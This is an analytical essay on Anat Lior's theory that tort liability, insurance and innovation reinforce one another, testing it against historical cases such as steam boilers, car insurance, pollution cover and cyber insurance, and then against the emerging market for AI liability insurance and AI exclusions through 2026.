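# Anat Lior's virtuous cycle of tort liability, insurance and innovation, applied to AI

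## What is the virtuous cycle, and how is it supposed to work?

The virtuous innovation cycle is a theory of how societies absorb dangerous new technologies through the interaction of technology, the law of accidents, and the insurance that pays when a business has to compensate someone it has injured. According to the theory, a change in any one of these leads to changes in the other two, and new products spread faster and more safely as a result. Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University who works on AI liability and insurance, named the cycle in *Innovating Liability* (2023), an article in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology. Her examples include steam boilers, cars and satellites, and she applies the theory to AI and quantum computing.

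The article appeared in 2023, though citations sometimes date it to 2022. Its footnotes include news reports from May 2023, and on 29 September Drexel University's *Lior Publishes Article in 'Yale Journal of Law & Technology'* (2023) announced it as recently published.

### The basic terms

Tort law requires someone who wrongfully harms another to pay compensation. In most accident cases, the injured person must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, as Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* defines it, the defendant must pay even if they took reasonable care and intended no harm.

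First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as fire damage to its factory. Liability insurance, also called third-party insurance, pays what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed. In underwriting, an insurer judges the risk, decides whether to cover it, and sets the policy's terms and its price, called the premium.

Insurers face two old problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Lior recounts that nineteenth-century lawyers thought liability insurance contrary to public policy for this reason. Adverse selection is the tendency of high-risk buyers to take up insurance while low-risk buyers stay out. In Lior's example, Alex knows she is a reckless driver, so a policy at the average price is a bargain for her. Ellie drives very well and declines the same policy. If too many customers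 are like Alex, the insurer loses money and raises its price, which may push out the remaining careful drivers.

### From Abraham's spiral to Lior's cycle

The link between liability and insurance in Lior's theory predates Lior's article. Kenneth Abraham (2008), in *The Liability Century*, traced how American tort law and insurance shaped each other during the twentieth century, and described what he called a liability-and-insurance spiral. In this spiral, courts impose liability more readily where defendants have insurance or could get it, and wider liability leads more potential defendants to buy insurance. Plaintiffs then bring more suits and win larger sums, which raises demand for insurance again. Abraham and White (2021), in *Rethinking the Development of Modern Tort Liability*, later argued that insurers themselves intensified the growth of tort liability up to 1970 by carrying out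 their duty to settle suits against policyholders.

There is little doubt that tort liability came before liability insurance. Scales (2008), reviewing Abraham's book in *The Chicken and the Egg*, notes that liability insurance emerged only in the 1880s, centuries after the writ of trespass, an early English form of lawsuit for injuries. Lior agrees that liability came first at the start, but thinks the order may have reversed in some later developments, and doesn't pursue the question further.

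The cycle does not always work. In the 1980s, a federal cleanup program made companies liable for old pollution, retroactively and regardless of fault, and insurers withdrew from pollution cover. Lior uses Abraham's phrase "fight or flight" for the choice insurers face, and proposes three predictors of which they will choose: whether they can make a profit, what lawmakers will do, and whether one event could trigger many policies at once.

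Lior adds technology as a third element to Abraham's pair of tort liability and insurance. Legal scholars had already credited tort law with accommodating new technology, and insurance with spreading and reducing risk. Lior claims that insurance also enables innovation. She also takes a more favorable view of the spiral of growing liability and cover. When a technology is new, she writes, this growth can be good because it brings risky activities under insurers' management, though she concedes in a footnote that this depends on who buys the policies.

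Lior describes three routes through the cycle. In one, a technology causes new kinds of harm, courts or legislators respond with liability rules, and businesses buy insurance against the new liability. Her main example is asbestos. The illnesses appeared years after exposure, science helped trace them to their cause, courts devised new doctrines for the claims, and insurers had to rethink their policies. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, goes further and attributes the most important transformations of American tort law to waves of technological change. In one of his cases, however, the law moved from strict liability to negligence, which requires victims to prove fault, even though locomotives and factory machines inflicted worse injuries than people and animals had. New harm therefore does not always lead to wider liability, and without wider liability, demand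 for insurance may not grow.

Another route starts with insurance. Courts are slow, so cautious businesses buy insurance before any judge has ruled on the technology, and judges then make the rules knowing that this insurance exists. The remaining route starts with both liability rules and insurance already in place. Lior's central claim is that together they help a technology spread safely.

### Prices, data and safety conditions

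At the start of the cycle, insurers have hardly any accident record for a new product, so they may have to price cover near the worst case. Lior expects them to offer cover anyway if they see a profit in it, but with high premiums, low caps on what the policy pays, and many exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from the policy. She gives early cyber insurance as an example. If the new product replaces an older one, insurers can start from the older product's record.

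Customers then use the product, some have accidents, and the claims give the insurer data. Because most policies run for a year, the insurer can change its price and terms at each renewal. To prevent accidents, and so pay fewer claims, it can also make cover conditional on safety measures or on approval from a testing company such as Underwriters Laboratories. With better data, it can charge careful and careless buyers different prices, which is the standard remedy for adverse selection. It can also afford to raise the caps and drop some of the exclusions. Cheaper and wider cover brings in more makers and more customers, whose use of the product generates more data.

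Customers' own worries also matter to the cycle. Lior draws on research into electric cars that lists the risks buyers perceive: performance, money, privacy, time, psychological strain, social standing and physical safety. She argues that insurance can give buyers the assurance they want. It can clearly do so for money, and it may help with safety if insurers make products safer, but it is hard to see how it could help with social standing.

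For example, suppose a company makes warehouse robots, and each year there is a 1% chance of an accident for which it would owe $10 million. Its expected loss is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a year. In the first year, the insurer's best guess is 1%, but it cannot rule out 2%, so it charges $200,000. The extra $100,000 is a margin for uncertainty. Insurance economists call this gap between the premium and the expected loss the premium load. Some years later, the insurer is confident of the 1% figure and cuts its margin to a quarter of the expected loss. Then the company installs a device that halves the chance of an accident.

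| Stage | Yearly chance of accident | Expected loss | Insurer's margin | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, little data | 1% (best guess) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Later, good data | 1% | $100,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| Later, with safety device | 0.5% | $50,000 | $12,500 | $62,500 |

If the device costs $40,000 a year, the company should fit it, because doing so cuts its premium by $62,500. But this works only if the insurer can check that the device is installed and lowers the premium when it is. If the insurer charges every robot maker $125,000 regardless, the company pays for the device and saves nothing on its premium, which is a simple case of moral hazard.

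Without insurance, a rich company would still have reason to fit the device, since it would cut the company's expected loss by $50,000. A small company with assets of $2 million cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $20,000, and the device would save it $10,000. Tort law alone gives it too little reason to spend $40,000. A premium that followed the risk would give it enough reason, but the company has little reason to pay $125,000 to avoid a $20,000 expected loss. It may go uninsured unless a law, a customer or an investor requires cover. Lior acknowledges that innovators can use bankruptcy and similar methods to leave others to bear the losses. The arithmetic suggests that the businesses whose behavior insurance would improve most are among the least likely to buy it.

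Insurers also learn slowly about rare accidents. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies like the one in the example, and their accidents are independent. It will see no accidents in about 37% of years if each company's true annual chance of an accident is 1%, and in about 13% of years if it is 2%, so a year without accidents is weak evidence of which rate is correct. After 1,000 company-years, the insurer would expect ten accidents at the lower rate and twenty at the higher, and could begin to tell the two rates apart, provided the robots had not changed too much in the meantime. The loop should therefore work much better for frequent small accidents than for rare large ones.

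Lior considers several objections to this mechanism. She answers the moral hazard objection by arguing that insurers exclude malicious and reckless conduct, set safety conditions, and profit when their policyholders have fewer accidents. Another objection is that strict conditions, such as forbidding open code or stopping users from modifying their devices, could stifle the innovation she wants to encourage. She replies that such conditions have only local effects, that some delay may be welcome when safety is in question, and that insurers will refuse activities whose social costs are too high. The last reply is weak because, by her own account, insurers also refuse cover when they lack data, so a refusal is not necessarily a sign of high social cost.

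Legal scholars Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, whom Lior cites, raise the harder problem that insurers depend on risk for their income in the long run and may not welcome technology that removes it. In the invented example, the safety device halves the insurer's margin along with the company's risk. Lior accepts that Avraham and Porat may be right, and relies on pressure from the public and regulators to keep insurers supporting safety.

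### Courts and insurers compared

Lior makes four comparisons to explain why she thinks insurers would do this better than courts. She builds on Kyle Graham's study of how tort law has dealt with inventions.

The earliest accidents with a technology are often unlike the later ones. Some of the first lawsuits over cars, for example, concerned frightened horses. A court that decides such a case makes a rule that later courts may keep applying after the technology has changed, whereas an insurer that misprices an early risk can correct the price at the next renewal. This is probably Lior's best comparison of courts and insurers, since it depends only on how often each revisits its decisions.

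People also overestimate some new dangers and underestimate others. Courts decide which risks are unreasonable only when someone sues, often long after the product has reached the market. Lior argues that insurers can use their data to spot an unreasonable risk sooner and build it into the premium, though she acknowledges that they do not have this data at the start.

Lior also considers early adopters, whom courts have often treated as having accepted the risk and left without compensation. Insurers may treat them no better at first, and she accepts that some will refuse cover or charge very high prices. But she argues that insurers will start treating them better sooner than courts do, because they can take account of new evidence and safety features at each annual renewal. Insurers can also turn a vague legal standard, such as reasonable care, into specific instructions without waiting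 for a lawsuit.

The last comparison concerns the grace period that new industries often enjoy. Lior holds that lawmakers and regulators tend at first to value progress above safety, and that during this time probably nobody will be held accountable under tort law. She argues that insurance can compensate victims in the meantime. She also notes the contrary view that courts routinely penalize innovators and reward companies that stick to established designs. Her claim that leniency comes first rests partly on the work of the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who describes courts that award damages against a new industry and then reverse course once its benefits become clear. But that would mean the leniency comes after the earliest cases.

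The larger difficulty is that a liability policy pays what the policyholder owes, which is nothing if the law holds nobody liable. The victim's own first-party policy or a scheme that pays regardless of fault could fill the gap. Lior's argument about the grace period holds for those, but she does not clearly distinguish them from the liability insurance in her title.

### What Lior concludes

Lior argues that novelty does not make a technology uninsurable, and that insurance has a vital but neglected role in safe innovation. She therefore wants regulators to actively ensure that both manufacturers and consumers can get cover. She credits both insurance and tort law, and does not propose replacing either with the other. She does not call for a general duty to insure, but she accepts compulsory cover where the market fails.

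Lior also concedes that inventors produced the steam engine, the airplane and the internet without insurance, so her claim is about how quickly and safely a technology spreads once it exists. She supports this claim with historical cases and other scholars' work, but she does not compare an insured technology with a similar uninsured one.

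## Does the history of insured technologies bear it out?

Insured technologies rarely have a closely matched uninsured counterpart to compare them with, so a more modest question for each of Lior's cases is whether insurance made the technology possible, made it safer, or just followed it.

### Mills and boilers

Lior's earliest case is the British textile mill. Insurers had sold fire policies long before the first factories, but they had set their prices for domestic workshops, and a factory concentrated far more risk in one place. According to the historian Robin Pearson, whose work she uses, mills and warehouses burned so frequently from the 1790s that premiums often failed to cover the losses. Insurers gathered new information, adjusted their prices, and came to influence the materials and design of the buildings they covered.

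This is close to the cycle Lior describes. While premiums fell short of losses, insurers were in effect subsidizing mill owners. No insurer intended this, but it may have helped mills spread. It is harder to judge how much safer the mills became, because Lior gives no fire rates from before and after.

Fire insurance is also first-party insurance. A mill owner whose building burns down loses business as well as the building, so he has his own reasons to prevent fires. A company has fewer such reasons to avoid injuring strangers. Lior makes this point herself when she explains why liability insurance appeared so much later than fire and marine insurance.

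The boiler case is stronger. Factories had used steam power since the eighteenth century, and boilers exploded often. In 1850 an explosion in Hague Street, New York, killed 67 workers, and three years later the state legislature authorized companies to insure boilers against explosion and the resulting harm to life and property. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company followed in 1866. Insurers sent engineers to inspect their customers' boilers and compiled accident statistics that let investigators compare boiler designs for the first time. Insurance arrived about a century after steam power, so it clearly did not make the technology possible, but how much safer it made boilers is an open question.

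The legal historian John Witt, on whom Lior relies here, concludes that the insurers' measures sharply reduced explosions, but the figures in her article do not show this by themselves. According to Hartford's company history, there was almost one explosion every four days in the 1850s, or about 90 a year. For 1880 to 1886, after it had been inspecting boilers for more than a decade, the company estimated about 1,000 explosions, or more than 140 a year, with some 1,500 deaths and injuries.

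The number of boilers in use also grew, so the risk per boiler may well have fallen. Checking this would require a count of boilers and, ideally, separate explosion rates for insured and uninsured ones. Even then, stronger steel, better designs and state boiler codes could explain part of any fall. Still, inspection is the most convincing safety mechanism in Lior's historical account, because an engineer can find a weak boiler before it explodes and the insurer can refuse to cover it until the owner has it repaired.

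### Cars and careless drivers

In 1927 Massachusetts became the first state to make car owners carry liability insurance. Lior reports that insurers fought the law because they feared having to cover everyone at premiums that were too low. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, count only 22 states with compulsory cover by 1975, and 45 by 1997. Cars were common long before then, so compulsory insurance cannot explain their spread. It could, however, compensate victims when the driver had no assets to pay them. Some states also set up assigned-risk plans to find cover for drivers whom insurers turned away. This history supports Lior's view that governments may have to make sure cover is available, since insurers did not volunteer to cover everyone.

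Deaths per mile driven have fallen about twentyfold since the 1930s, and Lior credits insurers with pressing for seat belts and airbags. But persuading a government to require seat belts is different from making drivers more careful through premiums, and the best test of how insurance affects drivers suggests that it makes them less careful.

Cohen and Dehejia studied all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They looked at changes in coverage caused by compulsory insurance laws rather than simply comparing insurance rates with road deaths, because people may buy more insurance where the roads are more dangerous. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-point fall in that share raised road deaths by about 2%. They attribute this to moral hazard, meaning that drivers who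 bought insurance only because the law required it then took less care.

These two estimates imply that a compulsory insurance law should raise deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia tested this directly, they found no consistent effect on deaths, and the sign of the estimate changed with the specification. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and so drove more carefully, which offset some of the harm. That is plausible, but it makes the 2% figure less certain. The estimate also lost statistical significance when they kept only the years close to each law's passage. *On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, adds some support. It found that states that raised the minimum amount of compulsory cover tended to have higher death rates afterwards, other things equal.

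Cohen and Dehejia also examined no-fault laws, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and the right to sue the other driver is limited. They estimated that these limits on liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Earlier researchers had disagreed about the effect of no-fault, partly because most states introduced compulsory insurance at the same time and the studies did not separate the two. If this estimate is right, the threat of a lawsuit makes people drive more carefully, as tort scholars have long supposed, and insurance that removes the threat leads to more deaths.

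Lior answers the moral hazard objection partly by pointing to exclusions and safety conditions. She also argues that money cannot make up for bodily injury, so insured people still have reason to avoid accidents, and that some causes of loss, such as software flaws, are outside the policyholder's control. Finally, she cites the insurance scholar Tom Baker, who argued that talk of moral hazard tends to shift the burden of preventing accidents onto workers and consumers, even though employers and manufacturers usually have more power to prevent them.

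Drivers are a hard case for the first of these replies, because insurance seems to have made some of them less careful even though they risk their own lives. A manufacturer whose product hurts only its customers or bystanders lacks that reason to be careful. But a boiler insurer can send an engineer to inspect the boiler, while a car insurer cannot watch how its customers drive. I would not expect the same moral hazard in both, and the difference suggests that monitoring matters more than whether a technology is new.

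Insurance also has benefits to weigh against moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia stress that it compensates victims and relieves drivers of risk, and they do not conclude that compulsory cover is a mistake. American courts accepted a similar trade-off early on. In an 1886 case that Lior describes, the Supreme Court let a shipping company take the benefit of insurance that its customer had bought on the goods, which weakened the company's reason to look after them. In Abraham's view, judges would tolerate some moral hazard if it helped to get injured people paid.

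### When liability grows and insurers leave

The cycle depends on insurance usually following liability, but CERCLA, the American clean-up law of the 1980s, drove insurers out of pollution cover. The law applied to old pollution and could make one company pay the entire cost of cleaning a site that several had polluted. Insurers faced claims under old policies that they had never priced for such costs. In 1986 the body that drafts the industry's standard business policy added an absolute pollution exclusion, which removed much of the cover for slow-developing harm that businesses had relied on.

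This episode shows a limit to what Lior sees as insurers' great advantage over courts, which is that they can change their terms every year. New terms protect an insurer only on policies it has yet to sell. If harm takes decades to appear, the insurer may still face claims on a policy it sold in 1965, and it cannot go back and charge more for that policy. Lior thinks lawmakers are unlikely to treat emerging technologies as harshly as they treated polluters, because the American government wants to promote these technologies and stay ahead of China. She makes an exception for technologies that may slowly damage the environment.

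Lines of insurance other than pollution were also in trouble. In 1985 and 1986 the price of commercial liability insurance rose steeply across the United States, and some buyers, including towns and day-care centers, struggled to find cover. Scholars still disagree about how much of this to blame on expanding tort liability and how much on insurers' own finances. Vaccine makers were in a similar position. Parents had sued over injuries they attributed to the whooping-cough vaccine, and some manufacturers had stopped making it. Congress responded in 1986 with a scheme that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault, later funded by a tax on each dose. This scheme, rather than private insurance, kept vaccines on the market by moving most claims out of the ordinary tort system.

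In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) use data on medical implants to trace what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Because Vitek couldn't pay, patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied it with a polymer. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants also faced many lawsuits. Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' business, and many decided the risk was not worth it and stopped selling to implant makers, including those whose devices had drawn no complaints.

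Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to implant patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they had helped to design or make the implant, and patenting recovered over the following four to five years.

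When a small innovator goes bankrupt, its victims look for someone richer to sue. If Vitek had carried enough liability insurance, its victims would have had less reason to pursue DuPont, and in that sense the case supports Lior's wish for wider insurance coverage. But Congress responded by taking liability away from the suppliers, which is not part of her cycle. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen, because start-ups there depend on large suppliers.

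### Cyber insurance

Lior treats cyber insurance as an exception to her theory, but it deserves more weight than a single exception usually would because it is the modern case with the most evidence. She cites an estimate that the market was worth $8.5 billion in 2021 and a forecast of $34 billion for 2031, and takes this growth as a sign that insurance has a vital role in supporting new technology. The growth shows that businesses want cover, but it doesn't measure whether their computers are more secure.

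Cyber insurance grew out of gaps in older policies. When companies first suffered losses from computers, they claimed under policies that neither named nor excluded such losses, which insurers call silent coverage. Insurers then excluded these losses from those policies and sold separate cyber policies to cover them.

The dispute over NotPetya shows how uncertainty about coverage can weaken the assurance that insurance is supposed to give users of a new technology. In June 2017 hackers infected the servers of a Ukrainian tax-filing program, and the malware spread to businesses around the world and encrypted their records. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under an "all-risks" policy, which pays for any loss it does not exclude. Its insurers refused, arguing that the policy excluded acts of war and that the attack was one,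 since Western governments had attributed it to Russia's campaign against Ukraine. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in January 2022, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, almost six years after the attack. The food company Mondelez settled a similar case with its insurer.

Lior offers three reasons for the cyber insurance market's troubles. Cyber risk is correlated, so one attack can hit many policyholders at once. Inexperienced insurers rushed in to make quick money and sold policies without sound models of the risk. States also wage war through computer networks, harming companies that have no control over the conflict.

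These reasons are sensible, but they show less convincingly than Lior needs that cyber insurance is an exception. Any technology whose users depend on the same software could have the first problem. Research by Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme, which she also cites, found cyber losses no more extreme than other kinds, so the problem may not be as bad as insurers fear. The second reason fits poorly with her theory. Elsewhere she describes the move from silent coverage to specialist policies as healthy because it gives insurers clearer knowledge of the risk. In cyber insurance, the specialist policy attracted sellers who did not understand the risk, and their arrival made the industry's knowledge worse.

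The evidence on prevention is more damaging. Lior herself cites research showing that cyber insurers often do very little to limit risky behavior before an attack and do not offer effective discounts for good security. They focus on helping customers after a breach. Tom Baker and Anja Shortland found that insurers developed sophisticated ways to limit the cost of data breaches and encouraged ransomware gangs to decrypt files reliably once paid, but largely left security decisions to the customer. Insurance may also attract attackers, who know that an insured victim can pay. Lior calls this third-party moral hazard, after work by Gideon Parchomovsky and Peter Siegelman, and admits that insurers cannot influence the criminals.

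At times, insurers have not even been able to get the data. The lawyers they hire to manage a breach often refuse to tell them what went wrong, for fear of losing legal confidentiality. An insurer that does not know what caused a claim cannot use that claim to price the next policy or warn other customers. Lior hopes that courts or legislators will fix this, and points out that more experienced insurers have begun to take over the market and push customers towards better security.

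Governments haven't done much to help either. In *Insuring Evolving Technology*, Lubin (2021) surveyed many proposals for reforming cyber insurance, including one paper that listed 23 government interventions. Legislators and regulators had not meaningfully implemented any of them. This is a concern for Lior's plan, which depends on active regulators.

### Does liability slow innovation?

Cases like these can show that insurers are able to act as safety engineers, as boiler insurers did when they inspected boilers. They cannot establish how often this happens, because Lior chose them, mostly from technologies that succeeded and that insurers eventually covered. There is little record of products that failed because nobody would insure them, and an insurance scholar has little to write about when a product spread safely without insurance. To her credit, Lior includes pollution and cyber insurance,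 and those two cases are enough to rule out a general law that insurance follows liability and makes technology safer.

Studies of many firms avoid some of this selection, though the main ones measure liability more directly than insurance. Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that, in theory, a firm that must pay for the full harm its product causes has reason to make the product safer. Liability also makes new products more expensive to sell, so it could increase or reduce innovation overall.

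Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that among American manufacturers, higher liability costs went with more innovation when those costs were low to moderate, and with less when they were very high. At the sample average, liability costs raised research and development spending, relative to the size of the firm's business, by 15%. The effect was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that firms were trying to design safer products.

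This supports the part of the cycle that links liability to technology, but it is weaker evidence about insurance. The study used a snapshot of large firms in the 1980s and measured liability by what they spent on liability insurance. High premiums therefore count as high liability, and we can't tell from the result what would have happened to the same firm without insurance. Galasso and Luo describe the finding as a correlation, but their own earlier work agrees with it. In 2017 they reported that medical-device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, probably because doctors then had less use for devices that prevent injuries.

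Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, the sued firm became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same product category. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after they ended. Applications in neighboring categories did not fall, and neither did the firms' patent filings. Devices that came out during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. So liability delayed new products for years but seems to have improved them, a tradeoff that Lior would probably accept.

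Insurers' own conditions raise the same worry about delay. Baker and Shortland warn that tight underwriting inhibits enterprise, while Lior expects insurers to adapt their policies as the technology improves. The cyber market suggests that insurers are, if anything, too lenient. Baker and Shortland found that when criminals changed their methods, insurers turned to governments for help instead of restricting their customers. Insurers competing for customers in a new market have an obvious reason to be lenient. This makes them less likely to stifle innovation than critics suppose, but it also undermines the claim that they make new technology safer, because that requires them to be strict.

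Lior concedes that major inventions appeared without insurance. This also serves as a reply here, since it suggests that insurers with strict requirements can hardly prevent invention. That is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with her description of liability insurance as "a catalyzing force of innovation itself." She can still claim that insurance speeds adoption, but none of her cases measures that. The implant study comes closest. Innovation fell when suppliers faced liability they could not predict and recovered once Congress had lifted it, so protection from liability evidently mattered a great deal to those firms. The study does not show whether insurance would have protected them as well as the exemption did.

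## How does Lior apply the cycle to AI, and what have insurers done since?

Lior's predictions about AI are a better test of her theory than her historical cases, because she made them before she could know the outcome. In 2023 she described insurance for AI as still mainly theoretical. Since then some insurers have begun selling AI policies, while others have started to exclude AI from the policies they already sell.

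### Why Lior thinks AI is insurable

Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, argued that any policy response to AI harms must include insurance. Her case relies most on the substitution effect. Most commercial AI takes over work that people already do and insurers already cover, such as driving trucks, guarding buildings or reading X-rays. An insurer of truck fleets can start from what it knows about how often human drivers crash and what the crashes cost, then adjust those figures as claims from driverless trucks come in. Lior also expects premiums to fall over time, since nobody would have reason to replace a human driver with a more dangerous machine. That reasoning is doubtful, because a business may also choose AI to save money.

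Lior contrasts AI with terrorism, which the legal scholar Michelle Boardman considers uninsurable because insurers know too little to price it. Lior thinks AI accidents will probably look more like car or workplace accidents than nuclear or chemical attacks, though she makes an exception for superhuman AI.

Lior's test of insurability has three parts: calculation, distribution and profitability. Calculation means estimating how often accidents will happen and how much they will cost, then setting premiums and reserves to match. Distribution means spreading the losses over a large enough pool of policyholders. Lior points out that car and malpractice insurers already have such pools and can add AI users to them. Profitability means that enough customers will pay a price that more than covers the claims. She expects AI insurance to meet this condition, because a hospital that replaces radiologists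 with AI will still want malpractice cover.

Driverless cars fit this argument well. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo compared claims from about 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. They found that the driverless cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The comparison was possible only because insurers already had a huge record of human crashes.

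Other kinds of AI fit less well. Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar whom Lior cites, objects that old data may become useless once a robot does the work. Lior again answers that the robot should be safer, but an insurer can learn from this only which way to adjust its figures, not by how much. Some AI products, such as companion chatbots, also replace nothing that anyone used to insure, so they have no earlier claims record.

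Substitution can also damage the pool. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% yearly chance of a misdiagnosis that costs $1 million. The expected bill is $10 million a year. If human doctors make these mistakes independently, the bill will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. Now suppose every clinic uses the same diagnostic model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that harms a patient at every clinic. The expected bill is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. The old premium would still match the average bill, but the insurer would go bankrupt when the fault occurred. Real cases will fall somewhere between these extremes, but the insurer cannot work out where from the claims history of human doctors.

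Lior worries less about adverse selection. She thinks that with a new technology both sides gain from sharing information, since the maker gets better terms and the insurer gets better prices. She admits that makers may hide their products' weaknesses to protect their reputation or trade secrets, or because they fear being refused cover. She answers that an insurer can reject a claim if the policyholder misrepresented the risk. That should deter lies, but it does little for an insurer that doesn't yet know what to ask. Rejecting a claim may also leave the injured person unpaid, a problem she does not discuss.

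### Fight, flight and the end of silent coverage

Lior is optimistic about AI on all three of her fight-or-flight predictors: profit, lawmakers' behavior, and widespread impact. She sees technology companies and their customers as a lucrative market and expects the race with China to keep American lawmakers lenient.

On widespread impact, she argues that AI products can run on separate platforms, unlike the shared systems that make cyber risk so correlated, and that insurers can press makers to keep them separate. This argument is the weakest of the three. She concedes elsewhere in the article that AI systems "run on common technologies and may be subject to common risks," and many businesses now do build their products on models from a handful of developers.

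Lior also predicts that AI coverage will develop as cyber coverage did, from policies that don't mention the risk, to policies that exclude it, and then to specialist policies or riders, which are paid additions to a standard policy. She expects both customers and insurers to end up more certain about what is covered.

### What the industry told Lior

For *E/Insuring the AI Age*, Lior (2025) interviewed underwriters, brokers, AI companies and AI users, mostly in the United States and Britain, to find out what insurers expected. She quotes at least twelve interviewees from ten organizations, in interviews held between June 2024 and February 2025. Six of the ten organizations were selling or developing AI cover.

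She also has ties to the industry. The research department of the broker WTW supported the study, and two of the twelve interviewees worked there. WTW's *Unveiling the quasi regulatory landscape* (2025) presents a report that the broker produced with her. Lior discloses in a footnote that she consults for Testudo, another company she interviewed, which was then developing AI liability insurance. The interviewees are likely to be more hopeful about AI insurance than the industry as a whole, though none of this makes the findings wrong.

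Even so, the interviewees disagreed about Lior's central prediction. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, expected AI to follow the path of cyber insurance, in which insurers excluded the risk from older policies and a standard market in new ones then developed. Lauren Finnis of WTW thought that insurers could fill the gaps by adjusting existing policies. She said AI is so hard to define that writing it into or out of a policy would be "terribly challenging." A colleague of hers expected no dedicated AI policy "for years to come," but did expect insurers to rewrite their contracts, because unclear wording tends to favor the customer. Clients saw no obvious need for a separate AI policy as long as their existing ones did not mention AI. Lior notes that AI insurers, cyber insurers and clients have different incentives, and their forecasts tend to match their business interests.

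The study's best evidence for the virtuous cycle is an anecdote from Munich Re. A company had built an AI product but could not persuade customers to trust it. In 2018, Munich Re agreed to insure the company's performance guarantee, which was the insurer's first AI policy. The insurance seems to have helped sell the technology, which none of Lior's historical cases showed so directly. But the story comes from the insurer, and nobody can say how the product would have sold without the guarantee.

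The interviews also showed that companies disagreed in 2024 about which data predict losses. Armilla, a Toronto start-up, prices coverage for a model on eight dimensions, including its training data and its performance in tests. Testudo's founders said that such evaluations do little to predict whether a company will be sued. If they are right, a company could improve its model's test results without getting a lower liability premium. Insurers can make AI safer only if they know which features cause losses.

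### The market in late 2026

When Lior finished the study, insurers were only starting to introduce exclusions for AI, and she named just two that had done so, Hamilton Select and Philadelphia Indemnity. In December 2025, WTW's *Insuring the AI age* described AI risks as still largely covered by policies that don't mention AI.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which wrote the absolute pollution exclusion in 1986, made exclusions for generative AI available to its members. Insurers can add them to the commercial general liability policy, the basic policy that American businesses buy against claims by outsiders. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one removes only defamation and similar harms. Insurers can use either version or neither. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further and drafted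 an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. It applies to almost any use of AI by the customer.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August. If each record is one policy, that is a tiny share of a market that serves millions of businesses. The article also reports that no admitted insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. An admitted insurer is one that a state has licensed and whose policies state regulators supervise. Specialist AI cover existed, but mostly outside the part of the market where an ordinary contractor or shop buys insurance.

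Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers had still not addressed AI in their policy wording by September. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm, estimated in a report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies not designed for them. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC insures AI agents, so it gains if insurers and customers see conventional policies as inadequate.

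Insurers seem to be excluding AI from more policies, though the extent of the change is less clear. In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies while most customers had not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risk to underwriters, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it.

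Exclusions may not bring the certainty Lior hoped for, and Finnis's warning about definitions looks sound. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects exclusions to lead to disputes over coverage. They commonly use the phrase "arising out of", which American courts often read broadly. Suppose a contractor uses a chatbot to draft safety instructions, a worker misreads them, and a passer-by is hurt. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, and the contractor could answer that it arose out of ordinary carelessness.

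Specialist cover has grown too. In 2025 Armilla began selling AI liability insurance through Lloyd's of London, the marketplace for unusual risks, backed by insurers including Chaucer. The policy can pay out if a model performs much worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it, so it may not cover an ordinary mistake by a model that was always imperfect. Relm, a Bermuda insurer, launched three AI policies in January 2025. One is for businesses whose existing liability policies may exclude AI, which is the sort of product Lior's theory predicts. Vouch, which insures start-ups, claimed to cover more than 500 AI companies.

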